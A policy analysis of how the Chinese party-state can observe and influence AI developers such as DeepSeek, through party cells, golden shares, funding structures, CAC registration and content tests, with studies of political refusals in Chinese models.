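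Shareholders defeated at least one proposed amendment. Lin and Milhaupt describe how Tianjin Real Estate Development, a state firm, failed to get the two-thirds vote it needed in January 2017. The agency in charge of state firms then paused amendments wherever the state held less than two-thirds of the shares. Four months later the company proposed the amendment again, and it passed almost unanimously.

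The same rule would protect an AI company's founder quite well, since anyone with more than a third of the votes can block a change to the charter. A founder might still give in, because officials can put pressure on a company without a shareholder vote.

Lin also found resistance from managers. About 14% of the companies that amended their charters did so more than once, which she reads as a sign of bargaining, since listed companies don't amend their charters lightly. The main dispute was over who would choose the company's personnel. The state firms that resisted tended to be nationally important ones with politically influential managers, and even after several rounds of amendments they had adopted far fewer provisions than other state firms. They were also less profitable, so some managers may have been protecting comfortable positions. If executives whom the Party appoints can resist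 in this way, a celebrated AI founder might be able to as well, at least for a while.

Lin and her co-authors also studied investors' reactions using event studies, which compare a company's share price around an announcement with the price predicted from the wider market's movements. Investors responded more favourably when the company was already under strong political influence, presumably because the amendment changed little there and might bring more official favour. They responded badly when the provisions let the Party control personnel decisions. These reactions suggest that investors took some provisions more seriously than others, but they don't show whether the Party later did what investors expected.

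### Party organisations at the AI developers

An undated MacroPolo overview of Party cells lists Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and virtually every other major technology company as having Party organisations, which would include Baidu. These organisations hold regular meetings and study sessions, and in some cases take part in business decisions. Their role in business decisions matters most for AI and is the hardest to check, because private companies rarely publish what their Party committees discussed. The charter studies cannot settle it either, since they cover what companies wrote in their charters and not what their Party committees did.

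Much less is on record about DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax. WireScreen traced their share registers, but these can't show whether a company has a Party organisation, because a Party organisation owns no shares. All four probably have enough Party members to need one. MacroPolo puts the Party's share of the Chinese population at 6.6%, so a laboratory of 200 people with the same share would have about 13 members, and the rule requires a Party organisation once there are three. But the federation's survey shows how many private firms have no Party organisation, so having enough members does not prove that any of the four has one.

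The 2018 code requires companies listed on the mainland to have a Party organisation. It does not cover Zhipu and MiniMax, which are listed in Hong Kong. WireScreen cites reports that DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai, in which case the code would apply to it.

Few of the industry's leaders seem to be Party members. A roster of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI, compiled by the news site The Wire China in February 2025 and reused by WireScreen, marks only seven as members. These seven are officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive. The roster may miss some people, since members do not always make their membership public, but it suggests a difference from state firms. The Party picks state firms' top executives from its own ranks and can discipline them if they disobey, but it lacks these powers over a founder who never joined.

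### Information or a veto

A Party organisation inside a private AI developer probably gives officials some information and a convenient way to pass on their wishes, but it rarely gives them a formal veto. The Company Law does not let a private firm's Party organisation block a product launch or demand a copy of a model, and few private firms have written such powers into their charters.

Von Carnap (2025) is more pessimistic in *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics*, arguing that Party cells, small state shareholdings with special rights, and pressure tactics together make the independence of China's technology champions doubtful. He may be right about the combination. A Party secretary who tells a founder that the city's leaders are unhappy cannot overrule anyone, but the founder knows that those leaders, or their superiors, can hold up a licence. The power in that case comes from officials'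 control over the licence, and they could have delivered the same message by telephone without a Party secretary.

The company's Party organisation is more distinctive as a source of information, because its members work inside the company and it reports to Party bodies outside. If some of the researchers who know about an unreleased model are Party members, news of it could reach the district Party committee without any official asking. But the Party constitution does not list reporting technical results among these organisations' tasks, and a Party secretary who works in personnel may know little about the model. The researchers may also own shares in the company and have good reasons to keep quiet. A local Party official who did hear about the model would still have to understand what it meant and persuade someone senior to act.

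Internet companies have tended to welcome Party cells when these eased regulatory pressure, and to lose interest when they were just a nuisance. A founder with a breakthrough might use the Party organisation to present the company as loyal, so that a takeover seems unnecessary.

All of this assumes the developer stays private. If state investors gained control of it, Article 170 would apply, and a decision such as whether to publish the weights would go to its Party organisation for discussion before it went to the board.

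## Ownership records: special management shares, state funds and founders' votes

State investors have bought into at least four of China's five independent frontier developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and StepFun. The holdings whose size is known are too small to win a shareholder vote. But a small shareholding in China can carry unusual rights, and for about a decade officials have used such holdings to gain a say in private media and internet companies.

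### Special management shares

A special management share, or golden share, is a small state stake with rights beyond its size. According to *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a report by Sayari, a firm that sells corporate-records data, Xi Jinping encouraged the idea in 2013 so that media companies could raise private money without the state losing all control of them. The Financial Times reported in January 2023, in an investigation republished by the NZ Herald, that the media regulator had advised state groups in 2016 to demand at least 1% of the company, a board seat and the right to review content when taking these shares. In May 2017 the CAC ordered all providers of internet news to adopt the system.

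The CAC usually buys the shares through its investment fund, the China Internet Investment Fund, which holds each stake through a separate small company. That company buys about 1% of one of the group's Chinese subsidiaries, and a new director typically joins the subsidiary's board.

| Group | Subsidiary the state bought into | Date and buyer | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo (social media) | Beijing Weimeng Chuangke Network Technology | Before 2023; CAC's fund | Unclear |
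| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology, now Beijing Douyin Information Service | April 2021; CAC-linked fund and two other state groups | Documented in the charter |
| Kuaishou (short video) | Beijing Kuaishou Technology | 2022; Beijing's state broadcaster | Unclear; the company denies a veto |
| Alibaba | Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology | January 2023; CAC's fund | Unclear |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Yayue Technology | October 2023; company with CAC-linked officers | Unclear |

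Among these companies, reporters have described the terms in detail only for ByteDance. The three state groups paid 2 million yuan (about $300,000) for 1% of its main Chinese unit. That would value the whole unit at 200 million yuan, so it was plainly not a market price. In return they could nominate one of the unit's three directors, and they chose Wu Shugang, a Party official who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary.

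The charter gives Wu a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the distribution of profits. He also votes on the group's top three executives and their pay. The other two directors can outvote him on some of these matters, but not on content. Wu must approve the appointment or dismissal of any editor-in-chief, in effect the chief censor, at ByteDance's Chinese platforms. He can also chair the content safety committee or choose who does.

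So the state has a veto over who controls what ByteDance's Chinese apps publish, and one vote in three on money and senior staff. If officials decided to treat a chatbot's answers as content, the veto might extend to them. None of the reported clauses mentions model weights or computing power. However, a director who sees investment plans would presumably notice a huge order for AI chips, and this access may be more useful than the veto to officials trying to find out whether a company has a lead. How much Wu sees is uncertain. ByteDance said that the unit holds the licences for Douyin, its Chinese video app, and the news app Toutiao, and has no visibility into the group's global operations. Wu might also be unable to see AI research in another subsidiary.

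The evidence on the other groups is much thinner. Two people involved in the Alibaba purchase told the Financial Times that the CAC wanted tighter control over content at the video service Youku and the browser company UCWeb. The new director, Zhou Mo, shares a name with a mid-level CAC official, which suggests but doesn't prove that they are the same person. Sayari relied on similar evidence for Weibo, where the CAC's fund owns the buyer and one of the buyer's directors shares a name with a CAC director. Kuaishou has said that the broadcaster has no veto over its business, according to a Reuters report that Sayari cites. The terms may therefore differ a lot between companies, and ByteDance's charter is a poor guide to what officials can do at Alibaba or Tencent.

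A person close to Tencent told the Financial Times that the company tried to get an entity from Shenzhen, its home city, as its state shareholder instead of the Beijing fund. The eventual buyer was a company whose officers Sayari links to the CAC, so Tencent seems not to have got the shareholder it wanted.

Chinese company records do not label golden shares, so Sayari looks for a stake of around 1% that traces back to a state owner, and a new director with no earlier connection to the company. An outsider using these signs could easily miss a golden share or mistake an ordinary state investment for one.

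### Why filings show only half the company

These purchases were all in Chinese subsidiaries, and a subsidiary's ownership can differ greatly from that of the whole group. Many Chinese technology companies have two layers. The top layer is a holding company registered abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, with a Hong Kong company beneath it. Foreign venture funds and founders hold their shares in the holding company, which is normally the company that lists if the group goes public. The lower layer is the operating company in China, which has the licences, employees and revenue. China restricts foreign ownership of many internet services, so the holding company often controls the operating company through contracts instead of shares.

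Only the Chinese company beneath the holding company reports its shareholders to China's corporate registry. The holding company files nothing in China, and the public generally cannot see its shareholder register. Outsiders can therefore see the domestic shareholders, including government bodies, but not the foreign investors or the founder's shares abroad.

StepFun shows how misleading this can be. The last register WireScreen obtained listed StepFun's founder, Jiang Daxin, as owning 99% of the Chinese company. Yet Tencent and several venture firms had invested in StepFun, presumably in the layer above.

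In April 2026 StepFun dismantled this structure and became a Chinese joint-stock company. WireScreen attributes the change to regulatory pressure on holding structures registered abroad. StepFun was reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong at the time. Moonshot is reportedly considering the same change. Zhipu is already listed as a company incorporated in China, which leaves MiniMax as the only one of the five certain to keep a holding company abroad.

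Replacing a Cayman Islands parent company with a Chinese one probably makes little difference to whether officials can get hold of a model, since the staff and the operating business were already in China. It matters more for a founder who wants to leave. While the parent is in the Cayman Islands, a foreign buyer can acquire the group by buying the parent's shares, and a foreign court can rule on disputes between the parent's shareholders. Once the parent is Chinese, Chinese law governs both the sale and the disputes.

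### Who owns the five independents

WireScreen traced the five companies' shareholders on 6 August 2026. It calculated look-through ownership by following each shareholder back through funds and partnerships to the final owners. If a fund owns 10% of a developer, and a city government supplied 40% of the fund's money, the city's look-through stake is 4%.

| Developer | Founders | Government bodies |
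|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, 81.6% | 0.28% |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, 51.8% | 18.1% |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together, 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, 22.7% of shares after a July 2026 share sale; founder control through 72.1% of votes at listing | No figure given |
| StepFun | Jiang Daxin, 99% on the old register | Awaiting the new register |

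The percentages for MiniMax cover the whole group, because its parent is listed, while those for DeepSeek and Moonshot cover only the Chinese company. MiniMax's founder keeps control through shares that carry extra votes. Zhipu's founders look the least secure of those whose position is known, since their 30.2% falls just short of the third of votes that would guarantee they could block changes to the charter. In practice it would probably be enough, because some shareholders rarely vote.

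None of the 13 direct shareholders of Moonshot, a Beijing company, is a government body, but WireScreen found 18 government bodies with indirect stakes by tracing the funds among those shareholders back to their investors. The national pension fund has the largest stake, at 7.4%, followed by Shenzhen's finance bureau with 2.7% and the central agency for state-owned firms with 1.3%. A district office has the smallest, at 0.1%. WireScreen also found stakes of 4.5% for state enterprises, 3.6% for government guidance funds (public funds that invest in favoured industries) and 1.8% for state-linked insurers, which it does not count in the 18.1% total for government bodies.

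This is good evidence about who would share in Moonshot's profits, but weak evidence about who controls the company. In an investment partnership, the managing partner normally votes the shares, and the investors who supplied the money have no say in the vote. To use the 18.1% as a block, the party-state would have to get national, city and district bodies to pressure several fund managers at once. Yang would still have more than half the shares, and officials with that much influence could pressure him directly.

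WireScreen sells this kind of tracing, so it has an interest in hidden state money looking dramatic. Its figures for Zhipu are easy to check because they come from the company's listing prospectus. DeepSeek is private, but WireScreen's figures for it also match other reporting. In November DeepSeek issued new shares that increased its registered capital by 21.1%, which should have cut Liang's stake from 81.6% to about 67.4%. The technology news site IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) gave his combined direct and indirect stake as 67.42%. Moonshot has no prospectus yet, and its 18.1% is WireScreen's own calculation, which has had no comparable check.

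### DeepSeek's first outside money

Liang's hedge fund had financed DeepSeek since 2023. In spring 2026, before taking any outside money, the company raised its registered capital from 10 million to 15 million yuan, and Liang's direct holding rose from 1% to 34%, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek increases registered capital by over 50pc*. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake* calls this a veto stake because it is just over a third. A partnership held the rest, and Liang already controlled all the votes, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*, a report on the funding by the Chinese technology site 钛媒体.

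DeepSeek's first funding round closed in June 2026 and raised a little over 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Jiang and Chen note in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* that there was earlier speculation that the state's semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, would lead the round. Instead, Liang put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money. Tencent invested 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital invested 3 billion each, according to a Chinese article translated by Sinocism (2026).

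The commercial investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, rather than in DeepSeek itself. They received no voting rights and agreed not to sell for five years. Only the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund bought shares directly, with a vote and no lock-up. The Information reported these terms, and Reuters repeated them in *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) but could not verify them. Bloomberg's sources also said that only the national fund had gained votes, according to a summary in Techmeme's *Sources*.

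The corporate registry confirms part of this. In July it listed two new shareholders, a partnership with 8.52% and the national AI fund with 0.28%. It does not record lock-ups or private voting agreements, so the only evidence for those comes from the unnamed sources.

The fund's 0.28% also fits the reported price. It invested about 1 billion yuan, and Sacra, an investor research site, derives a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan after the investment from a July filing:

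1 billion ÷ 350.88 billion = 0.285%

*DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (Guo, 2026), a Hangzhou news report, says the fund paid 980 million yuan, which would remove the small difference. Tencent's share is also consistent with this valuation. The partnership's 8.52% was worth about 29.9 billion yuan, and Tencent's 10 billion would be a third of that. *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (东方财富网, 2026), a report on the July filing, says Tencent holds just over 33% of the partnership. Jiang and Chen's source valued DeepSeek at about 400 billion yuan, but at that valuation 1 billion would have bought only 0.25%.

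### The October round

Talks on a second round began within weeks. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that DeepSeek suspended them in July, partly because Liang was annoyed that remarks to investors, widely attributed to him, had spread online. Few start-ups could risk keeping investors waiting over a leak. The round later went ahead, and at the end of October The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that the company had raised nearly $16 billion (105.5 billion yuan), more than ten times the 10 billion yuan minimum under discussion in July.

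Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) notes that DeepSeek has not published the amount or terms. However, the registry supports the report. On 17 November DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.4 million to 19.9 million yuan, and the new shares made up 17.4% of the enlarged company. If investors paid 105.5 billion yuan for them, the whole company was worth about 605 billion, within 2% of the reported 615.5 billion.

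The new register, as given in 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, has five shareholders:

| Shareholder | Share | Who appears to control the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, the original partnership | 49.70% | Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, for second-round investors | 17.27% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengli, for first-round investors | 7.04% | Liang |
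| National AI fund | 0.39% | The fund |

The national AI fund invested about another 1 billion yuan in DeepSeek. Because the company's valuation had risen, this bought only 0.16%. The new shares also diluted the fund's original stake from 0.28% to 0.23%, leaving it with 0.39% in total.

Liang controls the investors' partnerships through a small company of which he owns 99%. In a limited partnership, the general partner makes the decisions, however little money it has put in. 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026), another Chinese report on the filings, reports that Liang's company is the general partner of both partnerships, though it supplied only 0.0001% of the second one's capital. Much as with a golden share, a small stake carries outsized rights, but here the founder holds it.

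State investors supplied 27% of the second round, compared with 2% of the first, according to figures from The Information that 智东西 relayed in October. They included China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and the investment bank CICC. Their roughly 28 billion yuan would have bought a little under 5% of DeepSeek. But Guo writes in the Hangzhou news report that second-round investors in the partnership have no votes either. The state's economic share of DeepSeek is therefore now more than ten times its share of the votes.

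### What a 0.39% vote can do

If votes follow the shares, Liang controls about 99.6% and the national AI fund controls the rest, so the fund has no potential allies and cannot block a decision. It can attend shareholder meetings and ask questions, and as a direct shareholder it is probably better informed than the investors in the partnerships. Its access might help officials notice a breakthrough, but the accounts and minutes that shareholders usually see would contain little information about an unreleased model.

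To do more, the fund would need a special right, such as a veto in the charter or in an agreement with Liang. No published account of the two rounds mentions a veto or a board seat for the fund. This is only moderately reassuring, because the terms are private, and at ByteDance nearly two years passed between the purchase and the Financial Times's report on the charter.

The national AI fund may have got different terms from everyone else because Beijing insisted on a vote. It may also have had a rule against investing through a founder's partnership, as some state investors do, and enough standing to get different terms. Reporting for the business paper STAR Market Daily in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, 杨 (2026) heard of a state-funded investor that stayed out of the second round because of such a rule. Public evidence does not settle which explanation is right, but the second would make the vote look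 less like a first step towards control.

According to the same report, some investors asked for better terms through their fund managers and learned that the terms were not negotiable. DeepSeek also rejected at least one investor that several fund managers wanted to bring in, separately from officials' reported screening of its investors. Liang clearly has a strong bargaining position with investors, but a weaker one with officials who control things he needs, such as licences.

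### Managing an ecosystem or claiming the firm

It is not obvious why the state wanted a stake that gives the national AI fund so little power. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, offered an answer in The Wire China shortly before the first round closed. She and S. Alex Yang of London Business School describe China's system as "platform state capitalism", in which the government runs the country's innovation much as a technology company runs a digital platform. In their account, the government attracts firms with subsidies, regulates how they deal with one another, and makes it hard for them to leave.

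Zhang compares the national AI fund to Alibaba, which ties AI start-ups to its cloud service by making part of its investment in them as cloud credit. The fund began in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan from the third phase of the Big Fund, which exists to reduce China's dependence on foreign chips. Zhang argues that the national AI fund's investment in DeepSeek serves the same purpose, and that it is naive to see the stake simply as support for a national champion. If DeepSeek designs its widely used open models to run well on Chinese chips, other developers have a reason to buy those chips too.

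The size of the investment fits this reading. Two payments of about 1 billion yuan are roughly 3% of the fund's initial capital, which leaves plenty for chipmakers and other AI companies. The timing fits less well, because DeepSeek had already adapted its V4 models to Huawei's Ascend chips when Zhang wrote, before the fund had invested, so the stake cannot have caused that cooperation. DeepSeek also has not given up American hardware. According to The Information, one reason it doubled the size of its second round partway through was the rise in the price of Nvidia servers, from about 15 million to 19 million yuan each.

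Others see state stakes as a way to control the company itself. The Wire China reported that at a US congressional hearing in March 2023, Representative Dan Crenshaw cited the golden shares in ByteDance as evidence that the Party controlled TikTok. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, denied it. The state's 1% was in a Chinese subsidiary, and its documented veto concerns content in China, so the shares alone do not show that the Party controlled TikTok. Sayari argues more cautiously that golden shares can bring control over content and major investments, and sometimes a veto, and that officials could extend them from media to other industries. DeepSeek would be a natural place to start, since the state already holds shares in it directly.

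The two readings overlap, because Zhang's platform also has controls on leaving, and a government that can stop a company from leaving has a considerable claim on it. The readings differ over what officials would do if DeepSeek pulled far ahead. If officials mainly want to manage an ecosystem, they would press DeepSeek to use Chinese chips and to keep sharing its models with other Chinese firms, and Liang could keep running the company. If they regard the stake as a claim on the firm, they would want a say over the model's release and the company's research, which they cannot get with 0.39% of the votes.

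So far the DeepSeek evidence supports Zhang, mainly because state investors accepted terms that left them almost no votes. It would no longer do so if the state had a hidden veto. DeepSeek has reportedly hired Citic Securities, one of its state-backed investors, to prepare a listing in Shanghai, and the prospectus should show whether the national AI fund has any special rights.

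## Algorithm filing, model registration and tests of what the models say

The CAC, China's internet regulator, can learn things about a company's AI that a small shareholder cannot. Companies must file details of many algorithms with it, and must pass a content test before offering a chatbot to the public. The CAC is probably the party-state office most likely to learn routinely what a new model can do.

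### Filing an algorithm

The older duty comes from rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products each user sees. The final rules, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, took effect on 1 March 2022. A provider must file its algorithms if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a test broad enough to cover almost any popular app. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), by the law firm Han Kun, lists the five types of algorithm covered: those that generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter search results or make scheduling decisions.

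The provider has ten working days after launching the service to submit its name, the algorithm's type and field of use, a self-assessment, and a summary for publication. According to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, the CAC then either issues a filing number and publishes the entry, or rejects the filing and gives reasons. China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022) describes the website where anyone can look up entries. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert recorded that the first public list, in August 2022, had 30 algorithms from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

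Many of the 2022 rules, such as the duty to spread "positive energy", were too vague to enforce. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the filing system mattered more, because regulators learned from it which information was useful and what they could realistically ask companies to change. In January 2023 the government extended the filing requirement to software that generates text, images or voices, and to firms that supply such technology to others.

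### Registering a public AI service

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023; full English text from AGORA) added a harder step for chatbots and other generative AI. Under Article 17, providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment as well as file the algorithm. The article sets no deadline, but Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, read it as requiring both steps before launch. Baidu's wait to open Ernie Bot to the public in 2023 fits that reading. Model registration therefore works more like a licence than algorithm filing does, since companies use a filing to inform the CAC about something already running.

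A company applies through its local CAC office, and the national CAC completes the registration. An app that only calls a registered model over the internet needs just a local registration, but must display the model's name and number. Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that registration there took two months on average, less than before the city began guiding applicants one by one, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Foreign companies also have to register. Apple completed a new registration in November 2026 to extend Apple Intelligence to its tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

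By 31 October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had registered 1,245 generative AI services and its local offices had registered another 955 apps, according to the latest official count, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC registered 133 services in September and October 2026, more than two a day, so an official looking for one exceptional model would have to sort through many ordinary ones.

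A company that fails to register cannot lawfully offer its service to the Chinese public. The CAC's announcements cover only successful applications, so outsiders cannot tell how often it refuses one. Under Article 21, companies that break the Measures face the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators may issue a warning or order the company to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service, but the Measures do not let them confiscate the model.

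Enforcement is active, but the registers probably miss many products. According to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (July 2026), the CAC said in July 2026 that the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI applications had dealt with more than 14,000 products. That is more than six times the number of services and apps on the two registers in October. The campaign covered many kinds of violation, and some of the products may have been registered, but the total suggests that many small AI products reach the public without registering.

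### The content test

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets the numerical thresholds that a model has to meet. It has been in force since 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard is formally a recommendation, but one of its stated purposes is to support registration, which gives companies a strong reason to follow it. The organisations that drafted it include DeepSeek, MiniMax, Baidu, the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei, and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

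The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, and separatism. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

The company builds three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month:

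| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample for the test | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

Questions in the third bank must cover China's political system, its history, its ethnic groups and its "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. With the minimum sample of 300, a model that refuses more than 15 of them fails. To pass, a chatbot therefore has to discuss Chinese politics in a way that avoids the 31 risks, and cannot simply refuse every question on the subject.

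The company runs these tests itself and repeats its assessment after any important update. Regulators and outside evaluators can use the same methods to check the results. The CAC also does its own testing. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment account in which specialised CAC teams audited models and focused heavily on getting suitable answers to politically sensitive questions.

### Which questions the models refuse

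Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked individually, and events censored on Chinese social media. They asked each model every question 100 times, in separate conversations.

When asked in Chinese, the Baichuan model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, and some gave false ones. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

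Pan and Xu checked two other explanations. If Chinese training data caused the refusals, the models should refuse much less in English. They did refuse less, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models were less capable or more cautious in general, they should also refuse harmless questions. But the gap between the two groups was considerably smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the most forthcoming of the Chinese models, was also the only one from before the Measures took effect, though its university origins might also explain why it was more forthcoming. The study's main weakness is its age, since DeepSeek was the only Chinese model it tested from after 2023.

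Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models, including Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, each in three versions that differed only in the place names and the word for the government. One version was set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in invented towns. A model that avoids political requests regardless of country should treat all three versions alike.

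The Chinese models refused the China version substantially more often than the foreign one, and treated the foreign and invented versions much the same. Whether a request criticised the government mattered less than whether it involved organising people. The models were more likely to refuse to help with a peaceful rally in *support* of the government than with a written statement supporting it. Research on Chinese social media in the 2010s found that human censors likewise tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could lead people to organise.

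Liu and colleagues' comparison between countries was less conclusive. They asked Chinese and American models for help with political harms, such as rigging an election or planning a coup, and with non-political harms. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But when they shuffled the "Chinese" and "American" labels among the eight models, about a quarter of the arrangements gave a result at least that large. Leaving out two American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, made the difference disappear. This doesn't contradict Pan and Xu, because American developers have good reason to make their models refuse to help plan a coup but no reason to make them refuse a question about Liu Xiaobo.

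Refusal rates also depend heavily on the questions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked several models across a broad range of social topics from July to September 2025 and found that DeepSeek refused only 2.5% of prompts in English and 2.7% in Chinese. The refusals were concentrated on sensitive Chinese subjects, such as the persecution of intellectuals, so most users would rarely encounter one.

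They might more often get an answer with an official slant. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested nine models that can interpret images, some Chinese and some not, in 21,708 trials. All nine were more likely, by 3 to 26 percentage points, to frame their answers the way the Chinese state does when the prompt was in Chinese. Refusals showed no such pattern, and several models refused more in English. Since the non-Chinese models shifted as well, some of the slant must come from the Chinese text that models everywhere learn from. The third question bank gives Chinese developers a further motive to slant answers, because it penalises refusals on the subjects where the state has an official line.

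Neither Pan and Xu nor Liu and colleagues claim to have shown that regulation causes the refusals. Their experiments can't separate the effect of the CAC's rules from other differences between Chinese and American laboratories. But the CAC requires companies to restrict this content, tests whether they have done so, and can suspend their services if they haven't, so its rules probably contribute substantially to the refusals.

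### Filters on the server and habits in the weights

A company can restrict a model by filtering certain questions or answers on its own servers, or by training the model to refuse, which changes the weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the server filter but still gets the trained refusals.

DeepSeek seems to have done both with R1, its early 2025 model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) sent 646 politically sensitive prompts to DeepSeek's own service. The service returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer to some of them, which suggests a filter. Qwen3 Max also returned errors for some sensitive questions about Taiwan, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes these errors to a filter that stops the question before it reaches the model.

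*R1dacted* (2025) tested the R1 model without DeepSeek's online service and collected 10,030 prompts that the model censored, so much of the censorship is in the weights. *Bilingual Bias* cites research in which the censorship also passed to smaller models trained on R1's answers. Because the two R1 studies used different prompts, they don't show how much censorship the filter adds to what is in the weights.

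DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that the company used to make R1, censored only 13% of the same 10,030 prompts. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the prompts were ones R1 was already known to censor, and V3 may have refused others that R1 answered. Still, it suggests that much of R1's censorship came from its later training rather than from the text both models had learned from. The company released the two models within about two months of each other, under the same Measures, so the rules evidently left it some room to decide how strict to make each one.

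A server filter is a more flexible way to control a lead than trained refusals, because officials can order a change to it overnight. However, it affects only the company's own service. Trained refusals are included in every copy of the weights, though a skilled user can retrain the model to remove them. Neither would stop a copy from doing research or writing attack software, because the political restrictions cover different requests.

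### How far the rules reach into training

The tests are good evidence that officials shape what public AI products say, but poor evidence that they direct how companies train their models. The rules do cover some parts of training. Under the standard, a company must not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy". It must also filter all its training data and then check the result. When people check a sample of at least 4,000 items, 96% must be acceptable, and when software checks at least a tenth of the data, 98% must be. During training, the company must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality.

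Article 19 of the Measures requires providers, when officials ask, to explain the sources and types of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work, and to give inspectors technical help. The CAC has also changed what companies train on. In a report on its 2025 campaign against AI misuse, it said that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and set strict rules for collecting text from the web.

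That is real influence over the data, but its purpose is to control content. The Measures do not require a company to announce a training run, state how much computing power it will use, or report what the finished model can do. None of the standard's 31 risks is about capability. A model could become twice as good at AI research and get the same score, since the test only checks whether its answers are acceptable. CSET's editors doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard in an industry where companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

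An inspector could still pick up useful information by accident. Someone who spends a week asking a company's engineers where the training data came from might well hear about the next model. The Measures require inspectors to keep trade secrets confidential, which may limit how widely they share what they hear but would not obviously stop them from telling their superiors.

### Models the public never uses

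Article 2 of the Measures applies them to services for the public in mainland China and excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". A developer can therefore train a model far ahead of any rival's and use it internally without registering it.

Every frontier developer with a public chatbot is already a "provider", but Article 19 inspections cover generative AI *services*. DeepSeek would have to answer questions about the model behind its chatbot, and could do so truthfully without mentioning a stronger model that only its researchers use.

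The Measures treat access through a programming interface as a way of providing a service, but do not specify whether selling that access only to other businesses counts as serving the public. They also do not mention publishing model weights, and a company that posts weights for others to run is arguably not providing a service. The CAC could presumably still object, since the same company usually wants to register a chatbot too. Registering technology for export is a separate procedure under a different ministry.

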